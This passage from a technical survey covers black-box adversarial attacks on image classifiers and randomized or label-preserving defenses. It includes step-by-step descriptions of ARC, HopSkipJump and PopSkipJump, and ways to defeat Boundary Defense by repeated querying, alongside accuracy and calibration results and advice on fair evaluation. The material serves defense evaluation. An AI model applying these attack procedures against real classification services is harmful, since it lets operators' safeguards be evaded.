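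They also propose building one by training a first network adversarially, training a second on the adversarial examples of the first, and choosing between the two at random. On CIFAR-10, they report 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Two papers overturned this result. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) gets around the defense with a better attack, and attributes the error to Pinot and colleagues combining the networks' predictions in training but their logits in the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show why the usual attack on a randomized defense fails here. Like the averaging attack, it increases the loss averaged over the networks.

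For example, suppose two linear classifiers each give a picture a margin of 0.9, and their gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. The attacker may move the picture by a distance of 1.

| Direction of the attack | Margin of A | Margin of B | Average cross-entropy loss | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against A only | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Halfway between the two | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |

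The diagonal move has the higher average loss but fools neither classifier. An evaluator who maximizes the average loss would conclude that the mixture is perfectly robust on this picture, even though an attacker who targets just one classifier succeeds half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm, ARC, therefore attacks the networks one after another, starting with the most frequently used. It approximates each network as linear near the current picture, finds the network's closest decision boundary, and adjusts the change to the picture so as to cross it. ARC keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for two-class linear classifiers, ARC always finds a successful change if one exists and all the classifiers start out correct.

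The evidence for deep networks is experimental. The table gives accuracy for mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. Adversarial changes were at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale (4 for ImageNet).

| Data and network | Adversarial training alone, PGD | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
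| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under ARC, every mixture is worse than its first network alone. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the best choice was always to use the first network for every query. These results show that this training method does not find a better mixture, but they are consistent with the theorem, which is only that one exists.

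They also tested a more varied mixture of three CIFAR-10 networks, each chosen with equal probability. The networks came from DVERGE, a training method that gives each network different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial pictures built for the others. The moving-target defenses MTDeep and fMTD rely on this kind of measurement, as do the full-access tests of Morphence. Yet ARC reduced the mixture's accuracy to 14.9%. If each picture had fooled only one of the three networks, accuracy could not have fallen below 67%, so ARC must have found many pictures that fool two or all three. Pictures that fool several networks at once can be common even when pictures built for one network rarely fool another.

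ARC needs the gradients of every network, which a query attacker does not have. But an attacker who can tell from the scores which network answered could estimate each network's gradient separately and combine the estimates as ARC does, using several times the usual number of queries.

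## Attacks that use only the predicted label

Most of the defenses so far make the returned scores misleading, but a label-only attacker ignores the scores. A defense that never changes the predicted class therefore cannot interfere with such an attack. Defenses that randomize the class interfere to a degree that depends on the attacker's settings.

### How HopSkipJump works

Far from a decision boundary, every small change to the picture returns the same label, so the labels give the attacker no information about which direction to move in. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) therefore works at the boundary. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong but that looks nothing like the original, then moves it closer to the original.

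1. Blend the original with random noise, and raise the share of noise until the classifier makes an error. An attacker who wants a particular class starts from a real picture of that class instead.
2. Bisect toward the original. Query the midpoint between the misclassified picture and the original. If the classifier also gets the midpoint wrong, the midpoint replaces the misclassified end of the interval, and otherwise it replaces the other end. Repeat until the interval is tiny, and keep its misclassified end.
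3. Probe the boundary. Send 100 pictures that differ from this one by a very small step in random directions. Give each direction a weight of +1 if the classifier gets that picture wrong and −1 if it gets it right, subtract the average weight from each, and average the weighted directions. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong answers.
4. Move in that direction. In round $t$, the first distance to try is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. Halve it until the classifier gets the new picture wrong.
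5. Go back to step 2, with $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$.

Step 4 moves the picture off the boundary, and the next bisection usually returns it to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that if the boundary directions are exact, the process converges to a point where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. The closest boundary point must meet this condition, but the process may converge to a different point that also meets it.

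Labels are surprisingly informative once the attacker is on the boundary. If the boundary is flat nearby, $n$ probes in a picture with $d$ pixel values give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{d-1}{n}}}.$$

The factor $\pi/2$ would disappear if the attacker saw scores instead of labels, so a label-only attacker needs only about 1.6 times as many directions for an equally good estimate. The attacker makes many of its other extra queries because it has to start far from the original input and move toward it.

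### The ceiling for label-preserving defenses

Since AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Random Logit Scaling never change the predicted class, HopSkipJump would receive the same answers and have the same success rate with or without them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Dashed Line Defense neither helps nor harms in this setting.

This puts a ceiling on what any such defense can achieve. An attacker who receives scores can always discard them, so for a given query budget,

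$$\text{accuracy with the defense} \;\le\; \text{accuracy of the undefended network under the best label-only attack.}$$

An operator also gets the right-hand side by returning only labels. A label-preserving defense can therefore at best protect a model from an attacker as well as withholding the scores would.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran HopSkipJump against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, using 100 correctly classified pictures from ten classes. The table gives the median size of the change to the picture after a given number of queries.

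| Attacker's goal and measure of change | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, largest pixel change | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Any error, Euclidean length | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Chosen class, largest pixel change | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Chosen class, Euclidean length | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

By 5,000 queries, the median perturbation is well within the usual limits of 0.05 per pixel value and a Euclidean length of 5, so the attack succeeds on more than half of the pictures. This network's accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed 50% at 5,000 queries, even if the operator adds any defense that preserves the predicted labels. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that many queries would cost about $6.

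These medians also give reason to doubt some of the published results. Fu and colleagues report a worst-case accuracy of 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense on a WideResNet-50 after 2,500 queries. HopSkipJump's median is just above the 0.05 limit at 1,000 queries and a third of the limit at 5,000, so it is probably below the limit by 2,500, which would put the accuracy below 50%. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, AAA-linear kept 80.6% accuracy through 2,500 queries of Square Attack, while HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of pictures within the same limit after 1,000 queries. Neither comparison is exact because the networks differ, but both defenses were tested only against attackers who kept relying on the scores.

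The true ceiling on a label-preserving defense's protection is probably even lower. *RayS* (2020) describes a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and reports a higher overall success rate than HopSkipJump with fewer queries. Label-only attacks can also improve quickly. The older Boundary Attack, which proposes random moves along the boundary and rejects those that cross it, had a median pixel change of 0.234 after 5,000 queries in the same ImageNet test, about 14 times HopSkipJump's. A label-preserving defense protects less whenever someone publishes a better label-only attack, even if nobody has studied the defense.

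Success rates from newer label-only papers need careful comparison because some of these papers allow much larger changes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the Euclidean length of the change is below $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$. For an ImageNet picture 299 pixels wide, this limit is about 16.4, more than three times the limit in most tests of defenses.

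Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, are much harder without scores. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median pixel change in targeted attacks was still 0.091, so it succeeded on fewer than half the pictures at a limit of 0.05. NES, which uses scores, succeeded on 99.2% at the same limit with a median of 11,550 queries, although on a different network. A label-preserving defense can therefore add real protection against targeted attacks on large pictures, where label-only attacks still need many queries.

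An operator can raise the ceiling on robustness only by moving the decision boundary away from ordinary pictures, as adversarial training does. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested HopSkipJump on an adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3. Even with 50,000 queries, the attack succeeded on only 11.0% of the pictures.

### Why wrong labels break bisection

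Input noise, feature noise and random switching between models can all change the predicted class, so the ceiling does not apply to them. They also interfere with the bisection in step 2 of HopSkipJump, which never revisits a decision. After one wrong answer, the rest of the search takes place in the half of the interval that does not contain the boundary.

Suppose the original picture is at position 0, the misclassified one at position 1, and the boundary at 0.3. The attacker bisects ten times. The table shows where the search ends if at most one answer is wrong.

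| Wrong answer | Search ends at | True class of that picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | Wrong class, as intended |
| Step 1 (at 0.5) | 0.501 | Wrong class, but far from the boundary |
| Step 2 (at 0.25) | 0.250 | Correct class |
| Step 3 (at 0.375) | 0.376 | Wrong class, but far from the boundary |
| Step 10 (at 0.2998) | 0.2998 | Correct class, but almost on the boundary |

If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, all ten are right in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of searches. A late error does little harm, but 27% of searches have an error in the first three answers, which can leave the search far from the boundary. Nearly all the probes in step 3 of the attack then have the same true label, and the estimated direction is meaningless. HopSkipJump's default precision for Euclidean attacks requires 26 bisections on an ImageNet picture, and all 26 answers would be right in only 6% of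 searches.

Majority voting with three queries per midpoint reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, so all ten decisions are right in 75% of searches. But voting uses as many queries on easy midpoints as on difficult ones. Three votes also barely help close to the boundary, where a noisy classifier may return the two classes 51% and 49% of the time.

Gaussian input noise, by contrast, changes the label only when it pushes the picture across the boundary. At a distance $t$ from a flat boundary, this happens with probability $\Phi(-t/\nu)$, which is 10% at $1.28\nu$ and negligible at $4\nu$. The early bisection steps are therefore reliable, and errors in the later steps displace the search by only about $\nu$. This displacement still harms HopSkipJump, which then probes over distances much smaller than $\nu$, but it would be harmless if the attack probed over distances larger than $\nu$.

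### How PopSkipJump handles random labels

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, redesigned HopSkipJump for classifiers that give random answers. They model the probability that the classifier returns the original class at position $x$ on the line from the misclassified picture ($x = 0$) to the original ($x = 1$) as

$$p(x) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4s(x - z)}}.$$

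Here $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is how sharply the label changes there, and $\epsilon$ is an error rate that applies even far from the boundary. (This $\epsilon$ is not the perturbation budget.) An undefended classifier has $\epsilon = 0$ and infinite $s$. Adding noise to the input lowers $s$, and occasionally returning a random label makes $\epsilon$ positive.

In the noisy bisection, the attacker starts with a uniform probability distribution over a grid of values for $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$. Before each query, the attacker calculates which position on the line would give the most informative answer on average, then sends the picture at that position and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The attacker does not discard any part of the line, so if a wrong answer moves some probability to the wrong place, later answers move it back.

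The attacker then has to decide how many probes to send. The average cosine between the estimated and the true boundary direction is approximately $1/\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/(n\alpha^2)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly a probe's label depends on its direction. Solving for the number of probes gives

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1 - C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2}.$$

The attacker sets $C$ to the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach in the same round against a classifier without noise. More noise makes $\alpha$ smaller, so the attacker needs more probes. The attacker also uses the formula to decide when to stop bisecting. It recalculates $n$ every ten queries and stops once $n$ has changed by ten or less since the last calculation.

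Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first tested the attack on a digit classifier that replaced its answer with another class, chosen at random, 5% or 10% of the time. The table gives the median distance from the original image, as a multiple of HopSkipJump's median distance without noise, and the median number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | No noise | 5% random labels | 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
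| HopSkipJump | 1.0 (12,844) | 3.5 (13,333) | 6.0 (13,108) |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 1.0 (38,532) | 1.2 (42,009) | 2.2 (40,813) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.8 (27,560) | 25.5 (27,561) | 26.0 (27,551) |
| PopSkipJump | 1.0 (14,270) | 1.0 (17,856) | 1.1 (17,931) |

Replacing one label in twenty with a random one is enough to make the older attacks fail, while PopSkipJump needs only about 25% more queries to get nearly the same result as without noise. If errors are equally likely on both sides of the boundary, the formula predicts 56% more probes at the 10% noise level. The real increase may be smaller because a random replacement changes a wrong digit to the correct one only a ninth of the time.

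### Do randomized defenses add any robustness?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then randomized a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 network in four ways: adding Gaussian noise to the input, cropping and resizing the picture at random, switching off random units inside the network (dropout), or drawing the class at random according to the scores. On 500 pictures from each dataset, PopSkipJump's adversarial pictures after 32 rounds were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without randomization. They conclude that these defenses "offer almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks.

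That is true per round but not per query, because PopSkipJump sends as many queries in each round as it needs to cancel the noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that matching the noise-free result can take orders of magnitude more queries, and that an attack at high noise levels may take a million. The experiments show that randomization leaves nearby adversarial examples in place and that an attacker who sends enough queries can find them. The same defenses may still stop many attacks that are limited to 10,000 queries.

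The linear approximation from the earlier sections gives an idea of the cost for input noise. Let $\mu$ be the standard deviation of the attacker's probe in each pixel value. The label of a probe then depends on the sign of $\mu a + \nu b$, with $a$ and $b$ independent standard Gaussians, and the attacker needs

$$1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\mu^2}$$

times as many probes as without noise. As with scores, only the ratio of defense noise to attack step matters. HopSkipJump's default probes have a total length of the current distance from the original divided by $d$, while PopSkipJump's are 18.5% of that distance on CIFAR-10. The table shows the resulting factors for CIFAR-10 with $\nu = 0.01$.

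| Distance from the original | HopSkipJump's probes | PopSkipJump's probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 million times as many | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 12 million times | 37 times |
| 0.13 | 170 million times | 530 times |

These are rough calculations for a flat boundary, not measurements. Without a defense, HopSkipJump reaches a median distance of 0.56 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. The noise therefore matters little to an attacker who accepts any change within the usual Euclidean limit of 1, but it matters a great deal to one who wants the smallest possible change.

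The larger probes explain much of PopSkipJump's advantage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they dramatically improved HopSkipJump with majority voting on noisy classifiers, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. On an undefended network, HopSkipJump performed about equally well with probes anywhere from its default length up to the full distance from the original. The formula for $n$ seems to matter less. Multiplying HopSkipJump's number of probes per round by up to five made no visible difference to its result for a given total number of queries, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say the formula is not essential.

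Their measure of success also differs from the attacker's. Before measuring the distance, they use the network's true probabilities to move each finished picture onto the boundary, where the original class and the wrong class are equally likely. An attacker cannot do this exactly, and a picture on the boundary fools the classifier only about half the time. Moving the picture another $2\nu$ past a flat boundary raises this to about 98%. That extra distance is only 0.02 at $\nu = 0.01$, but at $\nu = 0.25$, which is common in randomized smoothing, it is 0.5, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

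None of these tests used ImageNet or limited the change to each pixel value. They also did not include random switching between separately trained networks, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention as a possible source of random labels. With two equally likely networks, the probability of the original class falls in two steps, one at each network's boundary. PopSkipJump models this probability as a single smooth curve, which fits the two steps poorly, though the attacker could still look for either one.

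Qin and colleagues report their label-only tests of RND in the paper's supplement, but earlier HopSkipJump results from *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* give some idea of RND's strength. The attack's success rate reached 46.6% with 200,000 queries and majority voting. If the attack used its default probes, that figure probably understates the danger, because majority voting cannot make up for a step thousands of times too small.

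If the operator averages out the noise before answering, the attack becomes easier again. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used HopSkipJump to attack a digit classifier that returns the majority class over many random points around the picture. The attack had trouble locating the boundary until they made its bisection coarser. It then succeeded on 82% of the pictures with 2,000 queries, changing each pixel by at most 0.3.

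### Noise only near the boundary

Every label-only attack of this kind has to query pictures near the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that an operator could exploit this, for example by returning "unknown" for pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. Aithal and Li's Boundary Defense similarly targets low-confidence pictures. If the top score is at most a threshold $\theta$, the operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every class's score and returns the class with the highest noisy score. (Aithal and Li call these scores logits, but they are the probabilities after the softmax.) Confident predictions get no noise, so the noise can be much heavier than if it were added for every picture. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, accuracy on ImageNet fell by amounts ranging from 0.5 points for a ResNet-50 to 1.5 points for Inception v3.

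The table gives the success rates of label-only attacks that aim for a chosen class, with $\sigma = 0.1$. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, and the label-only version of NES estimates a substitute for the score from the labels of noisy copies of the input.

| Data | Attack | No defense | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (θ = 0.5, 0.7) | Sign-OPT | 100% | 4% | 0% |
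| | Boundary Attack | 100% | 17% | 9% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 38% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 (θ = 0.5, 0.7) | Sign-OPT | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 18% | 7% |
| ImageNet (θ = 0.1, 0.3) | NES, label-only | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sign-OPT | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| | Boundary Attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 34% | 0% |

These are the lowest success rates reported for any defense in this literature against label-only attacks, but they are hard to interpret because of how success is defined. An attack counts as successful if the classifier assigns the finished picture to the chosen class, however different it is from the original. HopSkipJump starts from a real picture of the chosen class, so an attacker who returned the starting picture unchanged would usually succeed. A success rate of 0% means that the attack always ended on a picture that the defended model did not assign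 to the chosen class. This result is expected for HopSkipJump, because its last step moves the picture as close to the boundary as possible, into the region where the labels are random. The attacker could instead stop a little earlier, where the label is stable. The important question is how much larger the change to the original picture would then have to be, which the table does not show.

The noise also affects the two kinds of data differently. On ImageNet, the operator adds noise to 1,000 scores at once, and the largest of 1,000 Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 is typically about 0.32. A picture with a top score of 0.2 therefore keeps its class in only about one query in eight, and otherwise gets an almost arbitrary class. An attacker can exploit this by sending each picture three times and accepting it only if all three queries return the chosen class. Pictures above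 the threshold always pass, while one with a score of 0.2 passes about one time in 500. The attacker again has a sharp boundary to bisect, but it is slightly further from the original and finding it takes three times as many queries.

With ten classes the noise is much milder. If the top score leads the runner-up by 0.3, the runner-up overtakes it in fewer than 2% of queries, so the labels are unreliable only when the two scores are close. PopSkipJump was built for labels that become random gradually as the picture nears the boundary. HopSkipJump's drop from 100% to 7% on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to that attack's poor handling of random labels than to the strength of the defense.

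The threshold of 0.3 on ImageNet leaves another gap. Two classes tie for the top score on a boundary, so that score is at most 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 or more covers every boundary picture. A threshold of 0.3 misses those where two classes tie at, say, 0.4 each. Attackers who will accept any wrong label may not need to reach a boundary at all, because once they lower the top score to 0.2, the noise produces a wrong label in most queries.

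Aithal and Li tested two kinds of adaptive attack, one with larger query budgets and one with different step sizes, and found no significant change in the success rate. The budgets went up to ten billion queries per picture, which would take 116 days at one millisecond per query, so the attacks almost certainly stopped long before the limit. Aithal and Li did not test repeated queries, a majority vote or PopSkipJump.

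## Measuring the accuracy cost and testing a defense fairly

A low attack success rate can result from a strong defense or a weak test, and it does not measure how the defense affects ordinary customers. They may get a wrong label, a misleading score, or different answers for the same picture. These problems are worth measuring separately because a defense that avoids one often causes another.

### Wrong labels

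Dashtbani and colleagues measured how far each defense lowers accuracy on pictures that nobody has attacked. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Defense | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.9 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.44 | 0.51 | 3.95 | 2.1 |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 2.99 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
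| Boundary Defense | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the network, so an operator can't assume that one network's figure holds for another. On VGG-16, input noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by half a point and feature noise lowers it by three, while on ResNet-18 input noise lowers it more. The results differ partly because Dashtbani and colleagues chose the amount of feature noise separately for each network, picking the setting that stopped the most attacks. Fine-tuning a network to tolerate more noise also lowers accuracy, by nearly four points on ImageNet for RND-GF.

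A label-preserving defense should lose no accuracy, but the finished code is worth checking. Javeri and colleagues recorded losses of 0.1 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.3 on a ResNet-50 for AAA-sine, presumably because its optimizer sometimes gives the wrong class the highest score. Fu and colleagues recorded no loss.

A loss in accuracy also understates how many labels the noise changes. Noise turns some correct answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into correct ones, and the loss is only the difference. Fu and colleagues started from 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network had classified correctly, so they counted only correct answers that became wrong. With input noise of 0.02, WideResNet-50 mislabeled 4.2% of these pictures, RegNet-Y 4.3% and MaxViT-T 2.5%. With noise of 0.01, the shares were 2.6%, 2.3% and 1.4%. On a network with a clean accuracy of 77%, mislabeling 4.2% of the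 correctly classified pictures would lower accuracy by 3.2 points if the noise corrected no wrong answers.

Small test sets make these figures imprecise. Using 1,000 pictures, Javeri and colleagues report a loss of 0.2 points for input noise of 0.01 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.9 in the table. If the noise changes whether the answer is right on about 3% of pictures, the measured loss has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between the two results may be due to sampling error. With all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the standard error falls below a tenth of a point.

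### Distorted confidence

The usual measure of how far scores can be trusted is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by their top score. In each bin $b$, the average top score $\text{conf}_b$ should match the share of correct predictions $\text{acc}_b$, and the ECE is the average mismatch, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|.$$

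If 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average score of 0.90 and 170 of them are correct, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

A simpler measure is the distance between the model's scores with and without the defense. Dashtbani and colleagues used the Euclidean distance on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and Javeri and colleagues used the sum of the absolute changes on 1,000 ImageNet images, so their distances are not on the same scale.

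| Defense | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance, CIFAR-10: average (largest) | Sum of changes, ImageNet: average (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0268 | – | – |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.0302 | 0.033 (1.354) | 0.11 (1.03) |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 0.0454 | 0.087 (1.413) | – |
| Feature noise | 0.0267 | 0.028 (1.190) | – |
| Boundary Defense | 0.0263 | 0.024 (1.075) | 0.26 (1.77) |
| AAA-sine | 0.0220 | – | 0.28 (1.60) |
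| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0.0401 | 0.022 (0.680) | 0.33 (1.74) |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.027 (0.791) | – |
| Gradient Confusion | – | – | 0.58 (1.25) |

Random Logit Scaling (RLS) with the narrow range has the smallest average distance of any defense tested on CIFAR-10, which Dashtbani and colleagues count in its favour, but the second largest on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 distance is probably small because the network is already almost certain about most pictures, so pushing its scores toward 100% changes them little on average. The doubtful pictures, where a customer most needs the score, barely affect that average.

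The calibration column shows the damage more clearly. The ResNet-18 is right on 95.53% of the test pictures, so a service that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.0447, almost exactly the figure for RLS with the wide range. By this measure, the scores from that version of RLS are no more useful than bare labels. With the range from 0.5 to 10, RLS raises the ECE about three quarters of the way from the undefended value to 0.0447. RLS raises the ECE less than input noise of 0.02 does, but input noise of 0.01 raises it less than either version of RLS. The claim by Dashtbani and colleagues that RLS raises the ECE less than input noise is therefore true only for noise of 0.02.

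A low ECE is not enough either. A service that attached a score of 95.5% to every answer would have an ECE of almost zero, but users couldn't tell from the scores which answers to doubt. AAA-sine's ECE is low because an optimizer steers the top score toward a calibrated target, which doesn't establish that the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. To test that, the operator can set aside the 5% of pictures with the lowest scores, as if for human review, and count how many of the network's errors they contain, with and without the defense.

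Whether a customer is harmed depends on how they use the scores. Someone who sorts holiday photos by label is unaffected. Dashtbani and colleagues identify harm to medical users, who may act only on high-confidence predictions, and to systems that detect unfamiliar inputs, which often treat a small gap between the top two classes as a warning sign. They recommend RLS mainly where the top label matters more than the score.

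A service might send every picture with a top score below 80% to a person for review. The cat picture from the earlier examples has a true score of 57%, so it should always be reviewed. Under RLS with a range of 0.5 to 10, its returned score is above 80% on 76% of queries. When the range extends to 1,000, this rises to 99.8%. Dashed Line Defense returns 87.5% for it every time. Fu and colleagues give no calibration figures for their defense.

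Gradient Confusion can also affect customers who use the runner-up class, for example to offer a second suggestion. It works partly by moving weight from one rival class to another, so the second suggestion may be wrong even though the first is unchanged. RLS avoids this problem because it keeps all the classes in their original order.

### Different answers to the same picture

If noise flips a picture's label between two classes on 10% of queries, two submissions of that picture get different labels 18% of the time. Accuracy figures don't show this because they average over the random draws. A customer who wants to dispute or audit a decision may be unable to reproduce it, and a tester can't easily tell a software fault from an unlucky draw. Fu and colleagues consider inconsistent answers undesirable in general, which is one reason they recommend the deterministic version of their defense.

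Deterministic defenses give identical answers to identical files, but the score can change sharply when a customer resizes a picture or saves it again. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a true margin of 5.87 logits comes back as 5.91, while a true margin of 5.90 comes back as 0.03. With two classes, the corresponding scores are 99.7% and 51%. Saving a picture again could easily shift its true margin by 0.03. The operator should therefore submit each test picture twice unchanged and once after saving it again, and record how often the label changes and how far the score moves.

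### Why results for one defense disagree

Input noise at $\nu = 0.02$ is the best setting for comparing studies, because several groups have run Square Attack against it with the same limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value. The last column gives the share of pictures on which the attack failed.

| Study | Network and data | Queries | Attack settings | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
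| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | Standard | 73.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | Standard | 53.3% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | Standard | 24.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | Best step and repeats | 10.1% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Standard | 44.9% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Standard | 24.0% |
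| Qin and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Best step and repeats | 11.6% |

The two ResNet-50 results are the easiest to compare because Dashtbani and colleagues used the same 1,000 pictures and query budget as Qin and colleagues, and a pretrained network from the same software library. The main difference is that Dashtbani and colleagues kept the first squares at 5% of the picture and sent each candidate once, while Qin and colleagues tuned both settings. That probably accounts for most of the 14-point gap. The two WideResNet-28 results differ by a similar amount, 12 points.

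In the tests described earlier, larger first squares cut the failure rate on ImageNet by 11 points and, separately, averaging ten repeats at a fixed budget cut it by 18. Both make the true change larger relative to the noise, so their gains overlap and an evaluator can't add them up.

The query budget explains less than one might expect. On Dashtbani and colleagues' ResNet-18, Square Attack failed on 34.6% of pictures after 1,000 queries, 31.5% after 5,000 and 26.4% after 10,000. With weaker noise of 0.01 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, Javeri and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.5% with 1,000 queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues measured 85.9% with 10,000. So the lower budget can't explain why Fu and colleagues' figure for the WideResNet-50 is more than twice the one for the ResNet-50. The remaining possible causes are the network, its training and the attack code. Results for Fu and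 colleagues' networks differ by 20 points under identical conditions, as do those for Dashtbani and colleagues' VGG-16 and WideResNet-28.

Some of the disagreement has no visible cause. Dashtbani and colleagues give two success rates for Square Attack with 10,000 queries on the ResNet-18, 79.0% in one table and 73.6% in another. Sampling a different set of 1,000 pictures would rarely produce a difference that large. A five-point lead for one defense over another in a single run is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

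### Errors that noise produces by itself

An attack usually stops as soon as the returned margin is negative. Against a noisy classifier, this can happen by chance, and it becomes more likely as the attack makes more queries. If each query independently has probability $q$ of returning a wrong label, the probability that at least one of $N$ queries returns a wrong label is $1 - (1-q)^N$.

| Chance of an error per query | At least one in 1,000 queries | At least one in 10,000 queries |
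|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

Suppose an attacker lowers a picture's average margin to 0.15 and cannot lower it further. With the standard deviation of 0.04 measured on CIFAR-10 at $\nu = 0.01$, the margin falls below zero about once in 11,000 queries. Over 10,000 queries, the attacker has a 59% chance of getting at least one negative margin. The evaluation counts that as a successful attack, although the model classifies the picture correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

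This biases comparisons between defenses, because an unknown share of the successes against input noise are lucky errors that can't be repeated, and a label-preserving defense never produces such errors. The share is probably not large in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests. Their attacker succeeded 94.9% of the time against noise of 0.02 when it averaged 25 answers, which is more often than without averaging, even though averaging 25 answers shrinks the random spread fivefold and should remove most lucky errors. Ali and colleagues' stricter test also suggests that the share is not large.

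An evaluator can check whether an attack succeeded only because of lucky noise by submitting the finished picture again with fresh noise. Twenty repeats remove most flukes. If the evaluator requires at least ten wrong labels, a picture that the model gets wrong 10% of the time passes less than once in 100,000 of these 20-repeat tests. Pictures near the 50% threshold need more repeats. With 100, the estimated error rate has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

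When a picture fails this check, the attack has to continue from it until the query budget runs out. Stopping at the failed check and counting the attack as unsuccessful would overstate the defense's strength, because a real attacker would notice the failure and keep going. These checks count toward the budget, because an attacker who needs a reliable picture has to use queries on them.

As a baseline, evaluators can also run an attack that does nothing, submitting the unaltered picture up to 10,000 times and recording whether the model ever gets it wrong. The resulting "success rate" shows how much noise alone contributes to attack success under the first-error rule.

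Whether a single lucky error matters depends on the application. If a content filter publishes an image as soon as it passes, one error is enough for the attacker, and the first-error rate is the right measure. If another system will scan the same image later, the attacker needs one that fools the model repeatedly, and the repeated-error rate is the right measure. An operator who isn't sure which case applies should report both rates.

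### Choosing the attacks

Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack. They cited BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of black-box attacks, which ranks it as the strongest score-based attack. They also found in their first trials that Bandit and SignHunter were too weak to give meaningful results. Dashtbani and colleagues took most of their attacks from an earlier version of BlackboxBench. Starting with a public benchmark is sensible, and its shared code removes one source of disagreement between studies.

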